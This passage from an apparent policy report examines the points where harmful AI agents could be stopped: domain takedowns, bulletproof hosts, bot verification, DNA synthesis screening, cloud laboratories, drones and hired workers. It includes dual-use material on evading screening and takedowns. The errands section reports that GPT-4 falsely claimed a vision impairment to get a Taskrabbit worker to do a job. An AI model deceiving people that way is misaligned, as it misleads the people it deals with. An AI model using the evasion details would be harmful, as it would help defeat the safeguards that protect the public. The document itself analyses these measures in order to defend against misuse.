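| Registry | The name, including its website and email | Minutes to about two days, because other computers store old lookups | Everyone who uses an address under that name |
| Registrar | The same, for every name in the customer's account | The same | The same, plus any honest sites in the account |
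| Hosting company | The server, or sometimes a single page | Almost at once | Other customers on the same machine |
| Content delivery network | Its copies of the pages and its protection against attacks | Almost at once | Few others, but the site may stay online without it |

The right company to ask to take down a fake bank page depends on who owns the domain name. If a fraudster registered the name for the fake bank, the registrar can suspend it without harming anyone else. If an intruder hid the page on a school's website, suspending the name would also cut off the school's site and email, but the hosting company could delete just that page.

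A content delivery network has less direct power over a site than the hosting company does. It hides the address of the site's server, so people who want to complain to the hosting company may first need the network to identify it. If the network drops the customer, the pages remain on the server, but anyone can attack the server directly.

### The duties in ICANN's contracts

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, can't remove a website, but registries and registrars need contracts with it to sell names with generic endings such as .com. Since 5 April 2024 these contracts have required them to stop or disrupt five kinds of well-evidenced abuse, which ICANN lists as malware, botnets (networks of hijacked machines), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of the other four. Registrars must also publish a way to report abuse and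 must acknowledge each report, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026).

The list leaves out many harmful things an agent might do with a website, such as running a shop that never ships its goods or publishing intimate images. In January 2026 ICANN issued a breach notice over a failure to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domains allegedly used for investment and cryptocurrency fraud, but it had to rely on another section of the contract, as it explained at a meeting the next month (ICANN, 2026). The duties also don't cover country-code domains such as .ru, whose managers set their own rules.

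Figures from ICANN for the first six months, from its staff at that meeting, and from NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a registrar's summary of a later update, show how enforcement has developed:

| From 5 April 2024 to | Investigations | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2024 | 192 | Over 2,700 domains suspended and more than 350 phishing sites taken down |
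| 5 December 2025 | 463 | Four formal breach notices under the new duties |
| 5 April 2026 | Nearly 530 | Over 480 investigations resolved and more than 25,000 domains dealt with |

ICANN opened about 32 investigations a month in the first six months and about 19 a month after that. The drop doesn't show that abuse declined. According to CircleID, complaint numbers can change even when abuse doesn't, and a larger caseload doesn't prove tougher enforcement. The totals also omit domains that registrars suspended without ICANN's involvement. Still, 25,000 domains in two years is only about 1,000 a month, while a single operation against malware in May 2025 hit about 2,300.

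Malicious domain names often belong to campaigns of dozens or hundreds, according to ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025), but the 2024 duties let a registrar deal with only the name in the complaint. In August 2026, a working group proposed that confirmed abuse should trigger a check of the customer's other domains. At least the first two of the eight preliminary recommendations in the report from ICANN (2026) cover this "associated domain check". The proposal then went out for 40 days of public comment, so it doesn't yet bind anyone. In April, ICANN's staff also presented the *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), a plan for ICANN to look for registrars that neglect their duties instead of waiting for complaints.

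### How long takedowns last

The best measurements come from services that sell denial-of-service attacks, for a few dollars a month and up. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of police seizures of these services. They tested the services and recorded their activity every week, and visitors to seized domains landed on a page the researchers ran. They also compared four sets of attack records with predictions based on earlier trends and the time of year.

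| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new name to a working site | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | Fell for about six weeks at most | No significant change |

Weekly attacks fell by about 20% to 50% after the first wave, depending on the data source. Some of that drop may be due to Christmas, when attacks often decline anyway.

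Even after the services returned, their new domains attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, although most had nearly the same name. Operators announced the new names on Telegram, but customers who didn't follow those channels had trouble finding them because search engines had removed most of the services. An established domain name can therefore be worth much more to its owner than the few dollars a new one costs. The number of attacks still recovered, perhaps because customers went to new sellers.

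Some operators prepare for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that after an earlier operation against 15 such services in December 2018, one returned under a domain name registered six months before and was among the world's million most popular sites within three days.

Private companies have no more power than the police to keep a site down. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies the attempt to take down Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people and publish their private details. It uses all 10.1 million public posts since 2013, traffic estimates and the administrators' announcements. The forum's registrar had already dropped it in 2021 but gave it 14 days to find another, and the forum never went offline.

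The 2022 campaign was much harder for the forum to withstand. On 3 September Cloudflare stopped protecting it from attacks. The forum moved to a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later. Another protection company and the provider of its .top domain also dropped it. The forum was down for a week in September, and for another in October when several large networks that carry traffic across the internet refused to route to it. It came back through a hosting company its owner had founded, using networks that would still carry its traffic.

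By the end of the year its activity and traffic had fallen by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, but half of the core members stayed. Disruption like this would badly hurt an agent that sells to casual customers, but one that serves a small group of committed offenders could lose little.

The companies' actions also had side effects. Searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold for a few days after Cloudflare's decision, and an unrelated neo-Nazi group in New Zealand lost its site because it used the same hosting company as the forum. The same could happen to a harmless customer, such as a charity.

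Kiwi Farms also had an address on the dark web, where one supplier did seem irreplaceable because only two organisations issue security certificates for such addresses. One of them, the Greek authority Harica, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the forum's certificates. It postponed the decision a day later, after its staff had received threats and someone had politely pointed out how few alternatives the forum had. Harica's refusal was powerful because there were so few substitutes, but this also made Harica reluctant to go through with it.

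Seizing domains can also disrupt malware, because infected machines need an address to reach its servers. Hundreds of criminals used Lumma, a program that steals passwords, card details and cryptocurrency wallets. In May 2025 Microsoft obtained an American court order and, with its partners, seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, according to its *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025). Trend Micro, a security company, reports that this cut infected machines off from Lumma's servers. The operation therefore protected existing victims from further theft, whatever happened to the business later.

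Activity from the Lumma infostealer was nearly back to normal two months after the clampdown. Microsoft had announced that the US Justice Department had seized the central command structure, but SC Media's *Lumma infostealer recovers from global clampdown* reports that an attempt to seize the central server failed, which made the recovery faster. The operators moved some of their work to a Russian cloud company. In late October Trend Micro saw activity rise again and found changes in how the malware communicated with its servers.

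### Hosts that ignore complaints

A takedown request works only if the company that receives it is willing to act on it. Bulletproof hosting providers knowingly market their servers to criminals and ignore complaints. NCSC New Zealand's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from several governments' security agencies, explains that these providers increasingly resell servers leased or stolen from legitimate companies. The legitimate company may not know who the final customer is.

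Virtualine, a Russian-speaking provider, was one of the largest bulletproof hosts. According to Kapko's *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (2026), it received almost a fifth of the illicit payments to such hosts that researchers tracked in 2026. It told potential customers on a hacking forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". From March 2026 it also sold a protection plan. The US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes how, if the police asked about a customer, Virtualine would move the customer's servers to an unconnected shell company and switch them back on.

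American authorities seized the main domain of Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting provider, in October 2026. Dutch police removed dozens of its servers from a data centre, which took hundreds of virtual servers offline, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Within hours, Virtualine posted an open letter on a second domain saying that rebranding might take a day or less, Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) reports. TRM Labs considered the provider disrupted but not shut down, because customers might still reach its servers, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026).

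The customer records may harm an operator more than the loss of the domain, because the operator can replace a server in a day but can't take back the evidence on it.

Other networks could refuse all traffic from a bulletproof host. Each network has a number that other networks use to direct traffic to it, and Help Net Security cites a count of 50 bulletproof hosts that lost theirs in twelve months. But a host can get a new number in two to five business days and move its addresses over, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. Blocking a whole network can also cut off honest customers, because bulletproof hosts often spread their servers over several networks and occupy only a small part of each.

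Governments have therefore turned to the hosts' finances and suppliers. In February 2025 the United States, Australia and Britain sanctioned ZSERVERS, which DIGIT reports advertised itself as bulletproof. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July. In November the same three countries sanctioned Media Land, a host in St Petersburg, according to Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land* (2025). Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, announced sanctions on Aeza that month as well. The European Union sanctioned Media Land and its owner in July 2026, according to Willkie (2026).

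American sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. A data centre or network that unknowingly keeps serving a sanctioned host can still face a civil penalty. This gives legitimate suppliers a strong reason to check their customers, but the sanctions don't bind a supplier in Russia that has no American business.

People also use false names to evade the sanctions. The administrator of First VPN Service, which hid the traffic of ransomware groups, used invented identities to rent servers from companies that might have refused him, according to US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*. An agent that rents from such a middleman doesn't need a false identity of its own, only a payment the middleman will accept, and Virtualine took bitcoin without any checks.

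### Declared agents and the rest

Of the four kinds of company, only the content delivery network can also affect an agent with no public address, because it protects the sites that the agent visits. It can compare visitors across many sites by their network addresses, how their browsers set up encrypted connections, and the speed and order of their requests. The site's owner decides whether to admit, test or block visitors that look automated. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked new customers whether to admit AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and has blocked these crawlers by default.

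Until recently a program that wanted to identify itself simply stated its name in each request, and any other program could state the same name. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a cryptographic signature, as Visa's protocol does for payments:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere or much later.
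3. The content delivery network fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. It applies whatever rule the site's owner has chosen for that operator's agents.

A shop can use an operator's published key to verify that a request came from, say, OpenAI's agent, so it can block one misbehaving operator without blocking other operators' agents. But a fraudster can publish a key as easily as an honest company can.

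If an agent doesn't identify itself, the network has no signature to check and has to recognise it as automated some other way. A local agent that controls an ordinary browser over a home connection looks much like its owner. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using software that posed as the Chrome browser to visit sites that had blocked its crawler. Perplexity disputed this. Unlike Perplexity, an anonymous operator has no reputation to protect.

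Blocking every suspicious visitor turns away many real people, even with a good detector. Suppose a site has a million visits a day and 1% come from undeclared agents. A detector that catches 90% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would block 9,000 agents and 9,900 people. Most sites won't turn away that many customers, so they set a puzzle or ask for a login instead, and some agents will pass.

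Signatures could still help indirectly. If most legitimate agents come to sign their requests, a site can refuse all unsigned requests that are recognisably automated, without losing much business. An undeclared agent then has to pass as a person every time, which slows down copying a million pages far more than submitting a single form.

### Whether agents can rebuild faster than people complain

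To get a harmful site taken down, a person has to find it, collect evidence and write to the right company, which then has to read the complaint. An agent could register a new name and put the site back in minutes, so on this view complaints would always arrive too late.

The objection is right that an agent could rebuild a site quickly, but human operators already did. After the second wave of seizures, the attack services typically needed only 2 hours to get a site working on a new name, yet took 42 hours to return. They evidently spent most of the delay on something else, such as waiting to see whether the police would come back. An agent wouldn't need to wait, but it would still have to win back visitors.

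A site is worth replacing if it survives long enough to earn back the cost:

shortest profitable life = cost of replacement ÷ earnings per hour

Suppose a phishing site earns $3 an hour and a new name and server cost $2. The operator breaks even after 40 minutes. But messages already sent point to the old name, so the operator has to send new ones to bring victims to the new site. If the accounts and messages cost another $18, the site has to last 6 hours and 40 minutes to break even. A takedown after two hours would therefore make the operator lose money in the second case but not in the first. Quick takedowns and checks on bulk messaging thus reinforce each other.

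Defenders can also automate. Slides from ISPCP (2026), a group of internet and connectivity providers within ICANN, describe software that automatically adds technical evidence to abuse reports. They also describe large-scale sinkholing, in which a defender redirects a malicious name to its own server and learns which machines try to connect. ICANN's associated domain check would let a registrar take down a whole campaign after one complaint. If an agent held 200 names in one account, the registrar could suspend them all. An agent that spread them over 20 accounts would have to open and pay for each one. According to ICANN (2025), commenters also supported limits on registering names in bulk through software, which would slow an agent down before it had harmed anyone.

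A binding rule that registrars check a customer's other domain names may bring only a modest gain, since most already do this, according to EuroDNS's *ICANN 85 Mumbai*, a registrar's account of the debate. The rule would mainly affect registrars that don't, but an abusive customer would choose one of those.

Defenders also can't automate suspension decisions as freely as an agent can automate rebuilding, because their mistakes hurt other people. An agent that picks a bad name loses a couple of dollars, while a system that suspends 10,000 names a day and is wrong about 1% of them takes 100 honest sites offline each day. An agent could make this worse by sending the system false complaints about honest sites. CircleID's *Looking ahead* argues that any new policy needs a clear way for owners to challenge suspensions. Someone has to judge those challenges, so part of the process will stay slow.

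Speed makes no difference if the host doesn't act on complaints. Virtualine received its first warnings about child abuse material on one customer's server in January 2026, and it was still serving that customer when the authorities seized its domain nine months later.

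## Physical effects: gene synthesis, laboratories, machines and hired people

Software can't make or move anything by itself. In August 2026, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported 16 working viruses whose genomes AI had designed. The viruses infect bacteria and could lead to new treatments, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The genomes were only text files until someone in a laboratory turned them into DNA and tested whether they worked.

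An agent can cause physical effects in four ways: by ordering materials, using a laboratory that works for customers, controlling a machine or hiring a person.

| Route | What it supplies | Who could refuse | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering materials, such as synthetic DNA | A substance or a part | The supplier | The product and the customer |
| A laboratory that works for customers | Equipment, with skilled staff or robots | The laboratory | The instructions and the samples |
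| A machine | Movement, force or a camera | The seller, or nobody if the operator already owns the machine or hijacks it | Usually only the sale |
| A hired person | Hands, and presence at a place | The person or the marketplace | One errand, or every errand from one account |

A supplier knows more about a purchase than the bank that handles the payment, and a supplier of synthetic DNA can know enough to recognise a dangerous order.

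### From order to shipment

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from a sequence of letters that the customer uploads, then mail it to the customer. Medical researchers order it routinely. A very small share of possible orders would contain part of a dangerous virus or the code for a toxin, so many companies check both the customer and the sequence before they ship.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes how these checks work. Suppose a biologist at a new company places her first order.

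1. The supplier asks for her name, email address, phone number, delivery address, employer and website. It looks for her name on government watchlists and checks that the details fit together.
2. Software compares the sequence she ordered with databases of "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous organisms and toxins. Most orders contain none and go straight to production.
3. If the software finds one, the supplier verifies her identity more thoroughly, for example by video call. It also asks for evidence that she works in the field and for a description of what she will do with the DNA. A biosafety officer at her company can vouch for the project.
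4. The supplier ships the order, asks for more evidence or refuses. It may also report a suspicious order to the authorities.

Carter and colleagues compared an American framework, British guidance, an industry protocol and an international standard, all from 2024. All four call for an identity check on every customer and closer checks on anyone who orders a sequence of concern. Only the British guidance and the industry protocol mention a government identity document for such orders.

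Customers' answers are hard to judge. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers often describe the intended use only as "research purposes". Honest researchers in parts of Africa use personal email addresses even when they work at an established university, and a start-up may have no track record. Some customers are resellers, so the supplier has to rely on them to check the DNA's final recipient.

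An agent could complete the forms and write a plausible project description. A long publication record and a biosafety officer who answers the phone are harder to fake, so the closer check is a more serious obstacle than the basic one. Most of these checks work the same way whether a person or a program places the order.

Checking customers also costs money. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and AI-assisted review cost $1.18, with similar or better accuracy. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so human review would add 7% to 20% to the cost, and AI-assisted review less than 2%. A supplier that skips the check can therefore charge less, but the saving is shrinking.

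### How DNA compares with other materials

IFP, an American think tank, published that essay for staff of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA screening. With research partners, they assessed more than 200 other points where someone might stop a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA screening. Their reasons match most of the tests for a chokepoint.

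Some argue that engineering a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic almost always requires synthetic DNA. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. A DNA order specifies a sequence, which can indicate what the customer plans to make, whereas an order for petri dishes reveals little about its intended use. A supplier can also refuse one order without affecting other customers.

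Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is less sure about the need, noting that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). IFP also rates live pathogens as comparably important to secure. Synthetic DNA is therefore necessary for many, but not all, routes to a biological weapon.

Synthetic DNA is also too cheap for a spending cap to prevent its purchase. Material that cost one research team $300,000 in 2002 would cost less than $1,000 today.

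### How many suppliers screen

DNA does worst on the test about substitutes, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. Estimates of how much screening takes place appear to conflict. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, or about 10%, had screening that outsiders could identify. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites experts who think that all but 20% of orders are screened.

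Both figures could be right. The count of 69 gives a small workshop the same weight as a multinational, and it misses companies that screen without advertising it. The 80% is a share of orders, most of which probably go to large companies that have screened voluntarily for years. An honest laboratory's typical order therefore goes through a check, but the 80% is little help in estimating how many suppliers are open to someone who wants to avoid one.

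IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. A simplified version of its model shows why it doesn't insist on 100%. Suppose a malicious buyer picks suppliers blindly. If a share *c* of suppliers screen, and screening catches a share *e* of dangerous orders, then his chance of success on one attempt is:

s = 1 − c × e

If he fails, the supplier's report leads the police to him with probability *r*. Otherwise he tries again. His chance of eventually succeeding is:

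s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × r)

The table assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and that half of the failed attempts lead to an arrest.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Success on one attempt | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

If failed attempts never led to an arrest, the operator would eventually succeed in every row of the table, because a refusal would only delay him. Reports to the police are therefore as important as refusals, though they matter less when the police can't reach the operator.

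The model also depends on the buyer not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP compares this to hidden transmitters in American cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but they reduced theft sharply because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. The comparison is imperfect because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, while someone who needs a single order of DNA may take the risk only once.

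Tests have found weaknesses in suppliers' practices and in their screening software, which its makers have since updated. Monrad, who works at Sentinel Bio, and colleagues Janika and Tessa accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it less priority.

### The rules at the end of 2026

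The United States has made its screening rules a condition of research funding. A framework issued in April 2024 required anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. Suppliers attested to their own screening, and *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that there was no agreed way to verify their claims. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

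The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Researchers with federal funding must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The suppliers must also use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will run its own tests instead of relying on suppliers' claims. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

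The policy doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A malicious operator is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy affects him only if suppliers apply the same checks to all customers. Some may, because one procedure is simpler than two. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will, according to 王. But NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

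Certification could also reduce the uncertainty that IFP wants to preserve. Researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, so anyone else can probably find out too. A buyer trying to avoid screening could then make a better guess about which suppliers don't screen, but couldn't be certain, because a supplier without a certificate might still screen its orders.

Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to private customers. Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the act would apply to all suppliers that sell to American customers, with audits and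 adversarial tests. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

Industry largely supports a screening mandate. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies, signed an open letter calling for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies also have a commercial reason to support it, because those that already screen compete with others that don't.

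| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 |
| United States | Senate and House bills of 2026 | Suppliers generally, including those with only private customers | Not passed |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Suppliers, and makers of machines that produce DNA | Proposed in December 2025 |
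| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers and equipment | Proposed |

Zakaria and colleagues explain that the European proposal would require screening and the reporting of suspicious transactions. Britain's 2025 biological security strategy made mandatory screening a priority. IFP cites an estimate that British society would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on screening, mostly from a lower risk of pandemics.

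American rules can also affect suppliers abroad that want American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this economic pressure to spread screening without a treaty. For example, a German supplier told IFP's contributors that it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. The pressure may be weaker in China, where a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are based, because China has a large market of its own.

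### Machines that make DNA on site

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Its owner doesn't have to order each sequence from a supplier, so the sequences it makes go unchecked unless the machine checks them.

According to NTI, the new American policy requires a gene synthesis machine to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of the machine. A check on every job is stronger because it still works after someone resells or steals the machine. It also keeps a company involved after the sale, which isn't the case with a graphics card.

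But the rule covers only new machines. Gronvall told Science that many machines are already in use, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them, as 王 reports. IFP says few are in use but expects them to spread and to produce longer sequences. It also thinks cryptography could enforce screening on a machine with no internet connection. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody working full-time on securing these machines.

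### Laboratory skill

Someone who has obtained DNA still needs laboratory skill to turn it into a working weapon, and a language model might supply that skill by guiding a beginner. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work on tasks that resemble those in virus research. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet.

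Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Each group had about 76 people, so that is roughly four people compared with five. The tasks were very hard for both groups, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect of AI. IFP reports that the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks.

The trial is evidence that skill was still a barrier in 2025, even for people who could consult a capable chatbot. The chatbots' mistakes were part of the problem. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could make fewer of these mistakes, but people would still need practice in the lab. Sentinel Bio, which helped to fund the trial, expects every later trial to find a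 larger effect, but no comparable result with 2026 models is known.

### Laboratories that work for customers

An operator without laboratory skills can pay someone who has them. Contract research organisations employ scientists who run experiments for other companies. In a cloud laboratory, robots do much of this work, following instructions the customer sends over the internet. An agent is well suited to writing such instructions and could use the results to plan the next experiment.

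In 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in this way. Hindustan Times reports that they tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients in six rounds to find a cheaper way to make a standard protein. The cost of the ingredients fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and the project only varied the recipe for one well-understood reaction. It shows that a model can improve a process when robots do the physical work, but not that it can carry out a long and varied project that nobody has automated.

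There is no authoritative count of cloud laboratories, partly because companies use the term for anything from a few connected instruments to a complete remote service. Few offer outsiders a broad range of experiments. Emerald Cloud Lab in the United States is one, and Carnegie Mellon University opened another with Emerald's help in 2024. Contract research organisations are far more common.

A cloud laboratory can see much more of a customer's work than a cloud computing company can. Customers can encrypt files on a rented server, but a laboratory's robots need readable instructions, and somebody has to receive the samples and load the materials. The laboratory could therefore check the customer, the experiment and the materials before starting work. It may still not know why the customer wants the experiment, or what other laboratories are doing for the same person.

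It is hard to tell how far these laboratories use this opportunity, because there is no common standard for vetting their customers like the ones for DNA customers. The American policy of November 2026 covers purchases of DNA and synthesisers, but not experiments that a laboratory performs for others. When a laboratory buys DNA for a customer's experiment, the supplier may ask about resellers and end users, but it does not see the rest of the experiment.

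IFP names cloud laboratories and contract research organisations among the next chokepoints to secure. Sentinel Bio started a programme for them in November 2026 and wants better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. Because there are few cloud laboratories, they should be able to agree on a standard more easily now than after the industry has grown. But a standard that covered only automated laboratories would leave out most of the laboratories a customer could hire.

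### Drones, robots and industrial equipment

An operator who already owns a machine needs no further permission from a company to use it. A small drone can carry a camera over a neighbour's garden or a package over a prison wall, and software on a private computer can direct it. The main opportunities for checks are at purchase and registration.

In the United States, owners must register drones that weigh 250 grams or more. Most of these drones must also broadcast an identification signal with their position, which people nearby can receive. Registration helps the police find an owner who followed the rules, but it doesn't stop a drone from taking off. An owner can also build a drone from parts and ignore the registration requirement. There is no comparable federal register for ground robots.

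Manufacturers can build a stronger check into the machine. For years, DJI, the largest drone maker, blocked its drones from flying in certain restricted areas unless the owner obtained permission. In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, arguing that responsibility belonged with the pilot. A built-in check therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's willingness to keep it, unless the law requires it, as the new policy on DNA synthesisers does.

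An intruder who takes over industrial equipment does not have to buy or register it. In December 2015, intruders used Ukrainian power companies' own control systems to cut off about 225,000 customers. In April 2025, other intruders opened a valve at a small dam in western Norway, and water flowed out for about four hours before the owner stopped it, though nobody was hurt. The machines were already in place and connected to a network, so the attackers did not need any physical goods that a supplier could have withheld.

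No AI agent is known to have carried out either attack. To do so, an agent would need the same access as a human intruder and enough knowledge of the equipment to cause more than a brief stoppage. The remaining protection depends on the equipment's owner. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours by travelling to substations and operating the switches by hand, and a mechanical safety valve will open at a dangerous pressure whatever commands the control system sends.

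### Errands for hire

An agent can also pay a person to act for it. In an early test of this in 2023, GPT-4 hired a Taskrabbit worker. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and he did the job. The researchers operated the website for the model, so the test showed that the model could persuade a worker but not that it could manage the whole transaction.

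RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, was designed for AI agents to hire people. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents can commission errands such as collecting a parcel or attending an event. A Wired reporter who signed up that month earned nothing, and many of the offers he found were publicity for AI start-ups. The number of people registered is therefore a poor measure of how much work agents commission. So far there is little evidence of agents hiring people for anything harmful.

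Unlike a drone, a hired person can refuse a task, but only if it looks suspicious. Someone paid $15 to photograph a house could be helping an estate agent or a stalker. In 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died. Both said the men who hired them had told them it was a prank for television. Prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against one woman and accepted a plea to a lesser charge from the other.

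Dividing a harmful task among several people hides its purpose from each of them, but it also increases the number of people who might notice something. If each of *n* workers independently reports the job with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A single worker who saw the whole task might report it half the time. If the operator divides the task among ten workers, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting their part, the chance that at least one reports is 40%. If the parts look so innocent that each worker's chance falls to 0.5%, the combined chance is only 5%. Dividing the task therefore helps the operator only if the parts look much more innocent than the whole.

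If all the errands come from one account, the marketplace can see more than any single worker. It could notice that the same customer wants photographs of one house every evening. But odd-job sites have usually checked workers more carefully than customers, because they were mainly concerned about whom they were sending into people's homes. An operator can also spread the errands over several sites so that no company sees the whole pattern.

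Some people will do the work even if they understand it. In March 2024, men recruited on behalf of the Russian mercenary group Wagner set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. They knew that arson was a crime and did it for money. An agent with enough money could make a similar offer. Its recruits could be caught, as these men were, and could tell the police which account had paid them.

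Skilled workers are harder to deceive, so they are more likely to question the tasks that most require their expertise. A courier learns little from a sealed box, but a laboratory scientist who has to prepare, handle and test a sample will usually learn what it is.

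## Legal duties on the companies in between

Cloud companies, marketplaces and messaging services can often refuse to serve an agent, but many have no duty to check whether they should. Two kinds of law can create such a duty. Anti-money-laundering (AML) law, which banks already follow, requires a firm to check its customers and their payments even if nobody has complained. Intermediary liability makes a firm legally responsible for harm that it knew about, or was told about, and did not stop.

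### One fraud under both kinds of law

Suppose an operator has an agent advertise flats that don't exist and collect a $900 deposit from each applicant. The deposits go into a bank account the operator opened himself, and the agent posts the ads through an account on a classifieds site.

American anti-money-laundering law first applies when a customer opens a bank account. The bank must obtain his name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify who he is. The law applies again when payments look suspicious, for example when twelve strangers each send $900 and the money leaves within minutes. Those payments total $10,800, and a bank must report suspected crime involving $5,000 or more. The bank normally has 30 days from noticing the facts to file its report, and it must not tell the customer about it.

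The American bank doesn't have to stop the payments, though it may choose to. If a British bank suspects that a payment involves criminal money, it risks prosecution by going ahead without asking the National Crime Agency, which then has seven working days to refuse.

The classifieds site's duties depend even more on where it operates. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, protects a hosting company from liability for its users' material until the company knows the material is illegal. Every host must offer a way to report such material. A report counts as knowledge if a careful company could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the material is illegal. The host must then act promptly or lose this protection.

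In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher of information someone else provided. Since 1997, courts have mostly applied this protection even when the site had received a complaint, so an applicant cheated by an advertisement can rarely sue the site for leaving it up. The protection doesn't extend to federal criminal law, and Congress has made some exceptions. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

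| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must do | Where an agent strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AML law for banks | A person or company opens an account, or a suspicious transaction reaches $5,000 | Verify the customer, report the transaction | The verified customer may not be directing the payments |
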